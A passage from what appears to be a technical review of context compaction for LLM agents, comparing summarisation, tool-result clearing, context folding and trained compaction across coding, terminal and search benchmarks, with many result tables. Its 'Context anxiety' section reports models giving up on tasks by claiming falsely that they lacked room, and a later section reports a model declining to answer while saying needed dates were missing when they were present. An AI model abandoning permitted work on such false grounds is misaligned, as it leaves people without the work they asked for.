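| Kimi K2.5 | 70.9 ± 1.0 | 71.0 ± 1.0 | 69.5 ± 1.3 | 64.9 ± 1.3 |
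| GLM 5.1 | 71.4 ± 0.7 | 68.8 ± 1.6 | 69.3 ± 1.1 | 65.1 ± 0.8 |
| GLM 5 Turbo | 69.8 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 0.4 | 67.5 ± 1.1 | 63.3 ± 1.2 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 43.2 ± 1.3 | 43.6 ± 1.0 | 41.2 ± 0.4 | 30.7 ± 3.0 |

Nguyen and colleagues don't state the number of seeds, but the decimals in the larger models' results mostly fit averages of three runs, with the spread as a standard deviation.

The 32K column is a weak test because many runs would never have reached that threshold. According to *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (2026), the average run on this benchmark stays under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. At 16K every model lost about two points, and at 8K the four larger models lost six or seven. GLM 4.7 Flash, the weakest model, lost 12.5 points at 8K, nearly a third of the tasks it could solve with full context.

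Shorter contexts also reduced the total time GLM 4.7 Flash spent generating on one graphics card, from 234 hours to 112 at 16K and 89 at 8K. The cost per task barely changed for Kimi K2.6, which has very cheap cached input.

### Models that write their own summaries

Belcak and colleagues ran the same benchmark with summaries. At their tightest setting, 16K/12K, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 70.0% to 68.8% and GPT 5.6 Sol rose from 84.4% to 84.6%. Five open models, compressed to run on a desktop machine, varied much more.

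| Model | Full history | 32K/24K | 16K/12K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 72.6 | 73.2 | 67.8 |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 70.0 | 64.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65.2 | 65.8 | 58.0 |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 53.0 | 40.4 | 3.6 |

Belcak and colleagues attribute the collapse of Qwen 3 Coder Next mostly to its verbosity, which left too little room for useful work between compactions. This problem would have to be specific to bug fixing, because the same model scored 30.3% at 16K/12K on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 29.2% with its full history.

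They also tried compacting after every action. Each request contained the task and a written description of the current state. The model ran one command, read the result and rewrote the description, and the harness discarded everything else. The median run's largest context was 7,000 to 9,000 tokens. Opus 4.5 kept its SWE-bench score (70.2%), and GPT 5.6 Sol fell by two points to 82.4%. On Terminal-Bench, Opus rose from 47.2% to 51.8% and GPT fell from 87.6% to 84.3%.

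This is evidence that rewriting does not itself cause the damage, since the state was rewritten dozens of times in a row. The rewrite instructions may have helped. They call for a nearly verbatim copy of the task, the agent's current plan and next steps, and the conditions for finishing, so the result prepares the agent for its next step instead of recording what it has done.

Smaller models are worse at this. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models in nearly 35,000 runs, covering 65 combinations of what to compact, when, and by how much. The table shows the percentage of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, with three runs each. Each model's compaction threshold was low enough that about 85% of its uncompacted runs would have crossed it.

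| | Qwen3.5-35B | Devstral 24B | GLM 4.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 15K | 21K | 13K |
| Full history | 53.0 | 55.7 | 41.0 |
| Drop the oldest messages | 44.3 | 55.7 | 38.3 |
| Clear old tool results | 53.7 | 53.0 | 38.7 |
| Clear a tool result at every step | 51.3 | 38.7 | 41.3 |
| Summarise everything | 42.0 | 52.7 | 28.3 |
| Clear old tool results, then summarise | 52.0 | 54.3 | 36.3 |

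Both studies tested GLM 4.7 Flash in the same basic harness. Its score fell by two points with CliffCompaction at 16K and by about two when tool results were cleared at 13K, but by almost 13 when it had to summarise its whole history. Some of that last drop came from the 25-minute time limit, which many of the runs with summaries hit.

Results also depend on which model writes the summary. On 25 of the tasks, the Qwen agent solved 53.3% with its own summaries, 37.3% with summaries from a 9-billion-parameter model and 28.0% with summaries from a 12-billion-parameter model. Clearing old tool results before summarising reduced the loss to between one and five points. For all three models, clearing first and keeping the latest turns word for word each beat a structured summary of everything by 7 to 10 points.

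Averages hide changes in which tasks an agent solves. Satish and colleagues counted a task as solved if at least two of its three runs succeeded. The Qwen agent solved 53 tasks with its full history. When it cleared tool results and then summarised, it solved 52, gaining 7 tasks it had not solved with its full history and losing 8 that it had. Some of these differences would probably also appear between two sets of runs with identical settings.

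### Terminal tasks

Terminal-Bench tasks include building a program, repairing a server and processing data. Nguyen and colleagues used version 2.0, which has 89 tasks, to compare CliffCompaction with the summaries that Terminus-2, the benchmark's own harness, normally produces.

| Model and method | Full context | 32K | 16K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, summaries | 59.2 ± 3.4 | 58.4 ± 2.6 | 55.5 ± 0.6 | 43.0 ± 4.4 |
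| Kimi K2.6, CliffCompaction | same runs | 61.4 ± 4.3 | 61.4 ± 1.3 | 50.0 ± 2.4 |
| GLM 5.1, CliffCompaction | 49.8 ± 3.4 | 53.2 ± 5.3 | 54.3 ± 2.4 | 44.9 ± 3.4 |

One task is worth 1.1 points, so Kimi's apparent gain over full context at 16K is only two tasks, which is less than the spread between runs. The six-point gap between the two methods at 16K is more convincing because both have small spreads there. At 8K, summaries also cost $0.60 per task, compared with $0.40 for the full-context run and $0.25 for CliffCompaction.

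The result also held in Claude Code, where Nguyen and colleagues inserted CliffCompaction between the harness and the model. With CliffCompaction, GLM 5.3 Flash solved 76.7% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, and its peak context averaged 45K tokens. It solved 71.0% with Claude Code's own summaries at the same context size and 73.0% with the default 200K setting.

Shorter windows make runs cheaper, which leaves money for more attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Kimi K2.6 had a pass@3 of 74.2% at 16K, with the three runs costing $58, compared with 70.8% and $92 with full context. On SWE-bench Verified, pass@3 was 79.4% at 16K and 80.4% with full context. These figures don't include pass^3, which fell much faster in the AppWorld tests.

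Satish and colleagues got much worse results on terminal tasks, where 11 of their 12 ways of compacting lowered the Qwen model's score by 5 to 13 points on 40 tasks from Terminal-Bench 1.0. They suspect that a coding agent can recover its working context from code and patches, whereas varied terminal work depends more on intermediate output and the record of past actions.

That may be part of the cause, but the thresholds differed too. Each threshold was based on the sizes of the uncompacted runs, which gave the Qwen model 15,000 tokens on SWE-bench and only 3,000 on Terminal-Bench. With the simplest method, dropping the oldest messages, the Qwen model's context was compacted about nine times per run on terminal tasks and fewer than twice on SWE-bench. Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1 lost nothing on terminal tasks at 16K, so the very small threshold is the more likely cause.

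### Runs that outgrow any window

KernelBench runs can last longer than SWE-bench runs, which are too short to show what happens after many compactions. The agent writes graphics card code to run a given neural network faster than PyTorch, the standard library, and can keep improving it for as long as the test allows. On the 50 problems at the hardest level, a run can pass a million tokens.

| Kimi K2.7 | Steps allowed | Problems with correct code | Average speedup |
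|---|---|---|---|
| No compaction, 256K window | 200 | 86% | 1.30× |
| CliffCompaction at 128K | 200 | 94% | 2.23× |
| CliffCompaction at 128K | 400 | 96% | 3.58× |

Without compaction, 98% of the runs filled the window before step 200, at a median of 99 steps. So the comparison with 3.58× mostly measures the ability to keep working, much like Lewis's test in a 20K window. At equal total cost, the gap narrowed to 2.02× against 1.30×.

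The scoring also widens the gap. A problem without correct code counts as a speedup of 0.1×, and the average is geometric, so a few failures lower it sharply. Without the failures, the three averages work out to about 2.0×, 2.7× and 4.2×.

Other ways of compacting did nearly as well. At 400 steps, summaries reached 3.47× for about the same price ($8.10 per problem, compared with $8.32), and dropping the oldest turns reached 2.86× for $21.52. Low recall also hurts less here than it might elsewhere, because the score counts the best code from the whole run, even if the agent later forgets it and writes something worse.

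### A reasoning model in a 49K window

Most of the models in these sweeps write modest amounts of reasoning per step. VG and PS tested a 27-billion-parameter model that reasons at length, and compaction helped it for a different reason, mainly because a shorter history left more room for reasoning. As the last section described, its long sessions succeeded 12.3 points more often with Bud ContextCompact 2.0 than without it (p = 0.043). On one task, the uncompacted agent ran out of space for reasoning after 46 turns, with 27,000 tokens of history. The compacted agent went on for 177 turns, compacted five times and solved the task.

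The method has the agent's own model write a briefing that covers the goal, known facts, finished and pending work, and the next step. Before using the briefing, the software checks it for file paths, identifiers, error lines and numbers from the source and removes any that the model invented. All 134 compactions that took effect passed this check.

VG and PS were testing their own company's product, and their pooled p-value slightly overstates the evidence. Their first 60 tasks showed a gain of 13.5 points (p = 0.057). They then added 40 tasks, which showed a gain of 10.4 points on their own (p = 0.45), and pooled the two batches. Testing again after a near miss raises the chance of a false positive above the nominal 5%. However, the gain was similar in both batches and has a plausible cause.

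Compaction can help only if its threshold is low enough to trigger it. In their smaller test with a 56,320-token window, the agent solved 18 of 50 sessions without compaction, 21 with compaction at 24K, 19 at 32K and 16 at 48K. None of these differences is statistically significant, but the order of the three thresholds fits this explanation, because compaction rarely ran at 48K.

In the same test, an 8-billion-parameter model solved between zero and two of 50 sessions at every setting. It typically submitted an answer after about ten turns, with 5,000 to 8,000 tokens in its context, and almost half of those answers were empty. A weak model can fail long before its window is full, in which case a larger window would not help.

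### Training an agent to choose when to compact

A threshold can trigger compaction in the middle of an investigation. In *AutoCompact*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-Coder-30B to call a compaction tool itself, for example after finding the cause of a bug and before starting to fix it. With prompting alone, the model rarely used the tool.

During data collection, a stronger model, GPT-5.5-Codex, reviewed each step as it happened. It could move a compaction to a better time, add a missing file name to a summary, or replace a repeated search with the edit planned in the summary. The harness then carried out the corrected step, and the run continued from there. The agent trained on 1,052 of these runs, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded only patches that passed the tests.

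The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs. SWE-PolyBench Verified is a similar benchmark with several programming languages.

| | Context | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-PolyBench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, full history | 256K | 30.4 | 19.5 |
| Untrained, compaction at a threshold | 16K | 28.8 | 18.6 |
| Trained on corrected runs | 256K | 32.2 | 21.7 |
| Trained on corrected runs, then reinforcement learning | 256K | 39.6 | 24.5 |

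Moving the untrained model from a 256K window to a 16K window lowered its scores by only 1.6 and 0.9 points. Training raised scores by far more, but much of that gain probably came from better coding, since reinforcement learning rewarded only solved tasks. To check this, Zhang and colleagues ran the fully trained agent but ignored its requests to compact its history. Carrying out the compactions added only 1.9 points with a budget of $4.00 per task, but 19.9 points with a budget of $0.10, because a shorter history makes each model call cheaper and lets the agent take more steps.

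In another test, the trained agent used forced compaction at 16K as a fallback and beat the untrained model at every spending limit from $0.10 to $4.00. This shows that the training still helps in a short window, but it doesn't measure how much the trained agent loses when its window shrinks from 256K to 16K.

Reinforcement learning seems to have improved the summaries too. The share of summaries that left out the next action fell from 8.2% to 2.2%, according to a keyword search with some manual checks. Before reinforcement learning, one summary listed an unresolved syntax error but gave finishing as the next step, and the error made the patch fail.

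### Why code tolerates a short window

As with masked tool results, a coding agent can recover most of what compaction removes because its edits are saved in files. Even if a harness deleted everything from the context except the bug description, the agent could use version control to see which lines had changed and run the tests to see what still failed.

The rereading figures fit this account. Almost all the extra steps after compaction went to rereading files the agent had already opened, while the numbers of edits and tests fell slightly. Five more rereads per task are a minor burden when an agent has time for them, but not under a tight limit. Clearing a tool result at every step lowered Devstral's score on SWE-bench Verified by 17 points, and many of those runs ended at the step limit.

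Some information never reaches a file. Belcak and colleagues describe an agent whose tool tosses coins and reports each outcome once. An agent that relies on compaction will eventually fail when asked for the result of a particular toss, however good its summaries are, because the list of outcomes outgrows any fixed budget. They propose that the harness log every message and let the agent search the log.

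Ordinary coding has milder versions of this problem. If the agent tries a fix and undoes it, the project keeps no record of it, so after two rounds of CliffCompaction the agent may try it again. Losing an instruction the user gave halfway through is more serious, and the published pseudocode permanently protects only the user's first message. In SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, the agent gets the whole task at the start, so the scores can't measure this kind of loss.

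Nguyen and colleagues note that a complex harness needs a higher threshold than a simple one, because the window has to hold one useful piece of work as well as the fixed instructions. An agent can read a long file in sections, but it still needs room for the section, its reasoning and the edit together. At 8K that room is scarce even with short instructions, and a model that writes long replies can run out of room at 16K.

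## Search and document tasks as the window shrinks

A short window can hurt a search agent more than a coding agent, because a coding agent leaves most of its work in files, while a search agent's work is mostly what it has read and concluded. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, ran Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, on both kinds of task without compaction. When they cut the limit from 327K tokens to 32K, its score on SWE-bench Verified fell by about a fifth, from 55.2% to 43.6%. Its score on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions with a fixed collection of web pages, fell by two fifths, from 47.8% to 28.6%.

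One BrowseComp-Plus question asks for the title of a research publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations and has three authors, one of them an assistant professor in West Bengal. The agent has to keep track of several candidates and which clues each one meets while it opens more pages. In *Context Language Models* (Shao, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a search returned ten extracts of up to 512 tokens each, and a page could take 8,192 tokens. One search and two pages at those sizes would take 21,504 of the 23,560 tokens in the agent's budget.

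Agents' histories grow more slowly on coding tasks than on search tasks. In *CompAct-Bench*, the text that agents had to compact averaged 8,200 to 29,300 tokens on search tasks, depending on how far the agents had got, and 2,300 to 5,500 on coding tasks.

Questions about long documents raise a similar problem. Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* describes a test of 90 questions about some 1,400 reports on US federal finances, which go back to 1793 and average about 86 pages each. A question draws on 6.7 documents on average and 24 at most. One of the hardest asks for a forecast based on the net spending of five agencies over eight years, so the agent must find 40 figures in eight annual reports. Forty figures fit in a few hundred tokens, so the task needs little memory in Li and Wang's sense. The agent's difficulty is recording the right figures as it reads. Later reports also revise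 earlier amounts, so a note that gives an amount without its source may become useless.

### Compaction by the harness or by the model

Devoto and colleagues used this test to compare two ways of managing a small context. In the first, the harness compacts when the context reaches 80% of the budget. It summarises the older history and keeps the initial instructions and the ten latest events word for word. In the second, the model itself calls a function that replaces any range of events with a summary it has written. The harness archives the originals, and the model can retrieve them by number. The model is also shown how full its context is, gets a warning near the limit, and is told to consider compacting only once its context is 85% full.

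The experiments tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 with context budgets from 8K to 512K tokens. With 32K, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 21% of the questions when the harness compacted the context and 56% when the model did. Kimi K3 scored 41% with harness compaction and 43% when it compacted its own context, but in the second case it read 36 million tokens instead of 62 million, about 41% fewer. With 64K, its scores were 52% and 57%, and compacting its own context reduced the tokens it read by about 11%. DeepSeek gained less from compacting its own context than GPT-6.1 Sol or Kimi did. Opus did worse when it compacted its own context, until the two methods converged at larger budgets. The gap also shrank for the other models as the budget grew.

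GPT's gain is too large to be chance according to the error calculation in the section on testing, but Kimi's gains could be chance. GPT's gain is also large because it started from a low score, about half of Kimi's, when the harness did the compacting.

The models used the function very differently. GPT, Kimi and DeepSeek called it in 42 to 53% of tasks, and Opus in 4%.

| Model | Median reduction in context per compaction | Compactions whose originals the model later reopened | Typical response to the first warning, at 64K |
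|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.7 times | 19% | Read the function's documentation, then compacted |
| Kimi K3 | 2.1 times | 7% | Compacted at once |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.8 times | 3% | Often inspected the history first, then compacted |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.5 times | 14%, from few cases | Gave its answer |

Opus probably fell behind because it tends to finish when warned. An agent that answers as its context fills up may have found only some of the documents it needs. If it continues without compacting, the harness drops its oldest events.

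The harness's rule of keeping the ten latest events may also have suited long documents poorly. In a related test with Qwen3.6-27B and a 32K context, the text left after an edit on document questions averaged about 10,000 tokens, or 60% of the prompt. If the ten latest events are that long, keeping them all leaves little room at 16K and none at 8K. Keeping only three events might have narrowed the gap, so the result is stronger evidence that this rule works poorly than that the model's judgement is good in general.

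Devoto and colleagues ran the same comparison on MLE-bench Lite, a set of 22 machine learning competitions in which the agent writes code to make predictions from data. Letting the model compact its context helped much less there, and only at the smallest budgets, probably because these tasks need far less context. This fits the coding results in the last section.

Devoto and colleagues don't know how any of the four models was trained, which is the study's main caveat besides the size of the two benchmarks and the use of small budgets to imitate long tasks. They conjecture that OpenAI has trained its models to manage their own context, since its Codex agent has an experimental mode for this.

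### Context anxiety

Some models stop or compact their context long before they run out of room. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) studied an early form of this, which they call context anxiety, where a model abandons a task, saying it would take too many tokens, even though it has enough. They gave six models Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks and had a panel of other models check the reasoning for statements such as "exceeds my capacity".

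| Model | Share of failures in which the model gave up for lack of room |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

These figures partly support Lawsen's side of the Tower of Hanoi dispute, since two of the models often stopped on their own. But the other four mostly failed by giving wrong solutions.

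Igbinedion and colleagues trace the behaviour to poor estimates of length. When asked afterwards how many tokens a solution had taken, models that had shown context anxiety overestimated by about 24%, and the others underestimated by 19%. Because the models gave these estimates after responding, the results can't show that misjudging length caused them to give up. Training on successful traces without statements of context anxiety cut the behaviour by more than half.

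Models judge prompt length badly. Shao and colleagues gave three models prompts of different lengths and asked for the number of tokens. With long prompts, the models kept giving the same few values, such as 6.2K or 9.8K. They estimated more accurately when the prompt included a correct count partway through.

Devoto and colleagues use "context anxiety" in a second sense, to describe a model that compacts much earlier than it needs to. They measured how full the context was at the first compaction, with and without the instruction to wait until 85%. Without that instruction, Kimi's median fell from about 84% to 29% of a 128K budget, and DeepSeek's fell from 83% to 40% of a 256K budget. GPT-6.1 Sol changed less. Opus almost never compacted with the instruction, but without it compacted regularly, at a median of 16% of 128K, or about 20,000 tokens.

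Compacting early saves tokens but can lose evidence. With budgets of 128K and above, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points below the harness-driven version when they were not told to wait before compacting. That gap is about seven questions, or roughly one standard error, so it is weak evidence for either model alone. GPT and Opus showed no comparable loss. Devoto and colleagues suggest that training explains some of the early compaction, because Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with a penalty for responses that exceed a token budget. Compacting early wastes space in a 256K window but may do no harm in a 16K one, where the agent would have to do it anyway.

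### The same models with other instructions

Claude Opus 5.5 managed its context well in another study. In *CTXAgent*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a paragraph of advice and two tools, one for replacing most of the history with a summary and one for replacing single tool results with one-line notes. The sessions were 101 to 115 turns long and consisted mainly of coding exercises and scientific programming problems. The window held a million tokens, so the models never had to compact. The table compares each model's cost with and without these tools.

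| Model | What it did | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Summarised three or four times per session | 16 to 58% lower (range for Opus and Sol, including harder sessions) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Used both tools often and wrote long summaries | Same range |
| Astra 6 | Used both tools often | About 50% lower |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Made many small replacements, with one or two summaries per session | About the same |
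| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Summarised in one session of three | 16% lower on average |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Made only small replacements | About the same |
| Muse Wonder | Made only small replacements | 20% higher |

Opus, Sol and Astra summarised when their context reached about 50,000 to 80,000 tokens. Most scores changed little, though Astra solved 71 of 80 scientific programming steps with the tools and 76 without them, and Fable's score fell 11% in the harder sessions. Each model ran only three sessions of each kind, and Busch and colleagues warn that results varied a lot.

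Opus probably behaved differently here than in Devoto and colleagues' test because the instructions differed. Busch and colleagues advised the models to summarise whenever they finished a substantial piece of work, while Devoto and colleagues told them to wait until the context was 85% full. The tasks also differed, since a session of separate exercises has natural places to compact, whereas an agent partway through a document question may still need anything it has read. An operator with a short window should therefore test the compaction prompt for each model before concluding that the model can't manage its context.

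### Free editing at 32K

Shao and colleagues go further and let the model edit its context freely. The harness copies the context into a file, the model changes the file with ordinary shell commands, and the next request contains the edited version. One agent wrote a short loop that replaced each fruitless search with a line recording the query. Another defined a function to shorten old results and used it 37 times.

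The test covered all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, using Qwen3.6-27B with a nominal limit of 32K and up to 100 turns. With free editing, the model answered 59.4% correctly. That is a relative gain of 11.4% over the best alternative, Codex-style summaries, which therefore scored about 53%, or six points lower. Free editing also took 21.5% less computation. Every method had the same limit, so the scores show which works best at that limit but not how much the limit reduces accuracy.

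Smaller models may not benefit from free editing. Without extra training, Qwen3.5-9B scored 39.9% with free editing and 37.7% with summaries in one of Shao and colleagues' tests. In another test with slightly different settings, it scored 28.8% with free editing and 34.7% with summaries. After reinforcement learning, its scores in the second test were 42.5% with free editing and 42.1% with summaries, and free editing used about 39% less computation.

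Advice on managing context also improved results in a memory test. The agent received batches of 100 random values and later had to return some of them exactly. It could pass by moving each batch to a file and deleting it from the context. Qwen3.6-27B got 38.3% right when it started with no such advice, and 74.2% after a stronger model had written advice based on Qwen's earlier attempts.

Frequent editing adds computation that a token count doesn't measure, because each edit makes the server recompute the KV cache from that point on. Shao and colleagues estimate that a turn with a 20,000-token prompt takes 7.7 times as much computation when the model has edited the start of the context as when it has only added to the end. Both they and Devoto and colleagues tried keeping the cached values of unchanged text after an edit, even though the model had computed them with the old text in view.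 Shao and colleagues cut total computation on BrowseComp-Plus by 35%, Devoto and colleagues cut the tokens to reprocess by 4 to 15%, and neither group found a loss of accuracy. This method requires control of the server.

### Training for a shrinking budget

*ContextBudget* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study from Zhejiang University and Alibaba, uses budgets of 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, which are closer to those of a phone. The agent decides whether to compact its history before each tool result enters its context. The harness holds the result back and tells the agent the length of its context, the length of the waiting result, and the space that would remain. The agent then keeps its history as it is, merges some blocks of it into a summary, or merges all of them, and the harness adds the result.

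In an invented example, the window is 8,192 tokens and the harness reserves 1,000 as a safety margin, which leaves 7,192. The context holds 5,200 tokens and the next search result is 2,900, for a total of 8,100, so the agent has to free at least 908 tokens before adding the result. If the result were 1,500 tokens, everything would fit and compacting the context would only lose information.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-30B to make this choice through reinforcement learning. The reward for a run depended on how closely its answer matched the right one, and was zero if the context ever exceeded the budget. The budget started at 8,192 tokens and fell by 1,024 after every 60 training steps until it reached 4,096.

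The test combined several unrelated factual questions into one task. Each question is worth up to one point, so the maximum score is the number of questions. The table shows the 7B results for three agents: Search-R1, which keeps its whole history; MEM1, which rewrites everything into a short state after each step; and the agent trained to choose.

| Questions in the task | Budget | Search-R1 | MEM1 | Trained to choose |
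|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16K | 2.02 | 2.35 | 2.76 |
| 8 | 4K | 1.06 | 2.35 | 2.58 |
| 16 | 16K | 1.64 | 2.39 | 4.11 |
| 16 | 4K | 0.60 | 2.39 | 3.80 |
| 32 | 16K | 0.37 | 1.21 | 3.25 |
| 32 | 4K | 0.07 | 1.21 | 2.06 |

Search-R1 loses half or more of its score when the budget falls from 16K to 4K tokens. MEM1's score doesn't change because its context averages no more than about 1,400 tokens, even when the budget allows more. Wu and colleagues describe their own agent as nearly unaffected by the budget. This is true for up to 16 questions, but with 32 it loses more than a third of its score. All three agents do poorly with 32 questions, and theirs does best with 3.25 points, or about a tenth of the questions right.

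Small differences in these results aren't reliable. For Search-R1 with 16 questions and an 8K budget, the paper reports 1.61 in one table and 2.50 in another.

The gradual tightening seems to have mattered most. An agent trained with a constant 8K budget almost stopped compacting after 100 steps, presumably because it seldom had to, and scored 1.39 on 16 questions at 8K. The agent trained with the shrinking budget scored 4.01 on the same test. Switching at random between 4K and 8K during training worked worst, and the reward collapsed after 180 steps. Telling Search-R1 how much space it had left barely helped, because it had no way to free any.

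On BrowseComp-Plus, the trained 30B agent scored 14.7% at 8K. The untrained 30B model scored 13.0% at 8K with no compaction, and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 13.6% at 128K. These scores are too close to show an effect of the window. They also can't be compared with scores in other papers, where the test setup can differ. The same 235B model scored 56.0% in Sun and colleagues' test, which used different search tools and 150 of the questions.

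### Writing the evidence down before it goes

In *LexiHorizon*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) applied Lindenbauer and colleagues' observation masking to web search, keeping only the five latest results in context, and used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B with this method. They also trained one version that kept every result and another with half the context budget. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three sets of search questions and how often the agent gave a valid answer.

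| Training and test setting | XBench | WebWalkerQA | BrowseComp-ZH | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128K, last five results visible | 59.8 | 35.9 | 38.5 | 99.9 |
| 128K, all results visible | 49.6 | 30.0 | 31.6 | 96.0 |
| 64K, last five results visible | 22.8 | 15.6 | 12.8 | 67.0 |
| Before training | 51.1 | 32.0 | 36.4 | 87.6 |

Hiding old results raised scores by 6 to 10 points. The agent that saw every result scored slightly below the untrained model on all three tests. With old results hidden, the agent made 54.9 tool calls per question instead of 29.5, and its final context averaged 19,303 tokens instead of 51,255. In 95% of runs, the final context was below about 28,300 tokens, which would fit in a 32K window with room for a short reply.

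That makes the poor 64K result surprising, but the limit probably disrupted training. Runs kept hitting it before reaching an answer and earned no reward, so the model drifted towards short, incomplete searches. The limit may also have counted results that the harness had already hidden. Either way, the 64K row measures the effect of training under a limit, and the finished 128K agent might lose little performance in a 64K window.

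Nong and colleagues also checked whether the agent recorded what it needed before the results disappeared. In 55 runs, a hidden result contained evidence for the answer, and in 44 of them the agent had already noted that evidence in its reasoning. All 11 misses were among the 32 of these runs that had more than 40 tool calls. A harness for a short window should therefore hide old results first and keep the reasoning as long as it can.

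### One branch per sub-question

Sun and colleagues' method, context folding, keeps long pages out of the main context. The agent opens a branch with a description of a subtask, searches and reads inside it, and returns a short message. The harness deletes everything in the branch except that message, much as PENCIL deletes finished reasoning. In one example, four branches reduced a history of 107,000 tokens to 6,000.

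The agent had a 32K-token window and up to ten branches, so it could process about 327K tokens in total. The results on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions distinguish the largest context at any moment from the total tokens processed over the run.

| Method | Largest context | Total tokens | Untrained (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 32K | 32K | 28.6 | 44.6 |
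| Full history | 327K | 327K | 47.8 | 54.0 |
| Summary when full | 32K | 327K | 38.6 | 52.7 |
| Branches | 32K | 327K | 42.0 | 62.0 |

Before training, both methods recovered about half or more of the score lost by shrinking the window to 32K. After training, summaries scored within two questions of the full history, and branches scored 8 points above it. That gain is 12 questions, or about 1.4 standard errors, which is too small to establish an improvement. The safe conclusion is that the trained agent did no worse in a window a tenth as long.

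When training rewarded only right answers, the score with branches rose to just 56.7%, and the main context grew from about 12,200 tokens to 22,300 because the agent read too much there. Sun and colleagues then added penalties for reading outside a branch once the main context was half full, and for straying from the subtask within a branch. The main context shrank to about 7,800 tokens, and 93.5% of runs finished within the limit, up from 80.6% before training.

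When Sun and colleagues varied the number of branches from 0 to 16, the score stopped rising beyond a total of about 320K tokens because the agent had already finished most of the questions. Longer tasks can use more tokens. When they combined 50 easy questions into one task, the agent opened an average of 32.6 branches, although it had trained with at most ten. Its advantage over an agent with a million-token context was also larger than on shorter tasks.

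## When less context gives better results

Some search and coding agents did slightly better with a short context than with a long one. The usual explanation is context rot, in which a longer context can lower a model's accuracy even when all the text fits.

### Short problems in long prompts

Context rot is hard to measure because longer inputs usually contain harder problems. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, avoided this by inserting filler between the facts and the question in short problems. They used GSM8K, multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), short programming exercises (HumanEval), and their own task, which gives the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three. They also asked the models to copy out the facts and the question exactly, to distinguish failing to find the facts from failing to use them.

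When filler lengthened the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy on the same problems dropped by 24.2%.

The filler in that test was essays, which might have distracted the model. Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank space and still saw large drops. Then they blocked the model's attention to the filler, so that it worked from the same tokens as in the short problem and only the distance between the facts and the question had changed. The table shows the percentage of problems that Llama solved as the blocked filler grew.

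| Task | No filler | 3,750 tokens | 7,500 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 97.0 | 86.0 | 62.0 | 73.0 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | 84.4 | 82.8 | 81.8 | 66.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 51.5 | 46.9 | 47.3 | 41.7 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | 51.8 | 35.3 | 40.8 | 7.3 |

Du and colleagues connect this to earlier work that attributes the problem to training, which leaves models biased towards some positions in the text. A harness that deletes old text also closes the gap, so compaction should remove this part of the problem. In their own remedy, which is similar, the model first copies out the relevant facts and then answers from the copy alone. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the prompt, this raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%.

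Larger models lost much less. With up to 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added the variables correctly every time. GPT-4o lost 7 to 9 points on GSM8K, and Gemini gained 6 to 9. The same table reports a large drop for Claude on MMLU, but that drop is hard to trust because Claude's scores on two different tasks are identical at every length, which looks like a copying error.

In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models current in mid-2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They work at Chroma, which sells retrieval software and so benefits if people conclude that a prompt should contain only the relevant passages. In their most realistic test, the models answered 306 questions about past conversations, once from the full record of about 113,000 tokens and once from only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short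 version. Letting the models reason first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Much of the gap for the Claude models arose because they declined to answer. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history didn't give the dates it needed, although the dates were there. The short prompts also relied on labels that marked the relevant passages. Real retrieval software would miss some of those passages, so the gap is the most that retrieval could gain.

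Context rot probably has no simple explanation. All 18 models found a hidden sentence more easily when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays. Hong and colleagues don't explain this result or offer a mechanism for the general decline.

### Tasks with more to read

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tests models as agents on fixed tasks with increasing amounts of surrounding material. In one task, the agent collects final exam details from a course website and emails and enters them in a spreadsheet. The benchmark can generate versions of this task with few or many courses. It measures the size of each version by the number of tokens an agent would read if it fetched everything relevant. Each score in the table is the percentage of 75 runs that succeeded.

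| Model | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
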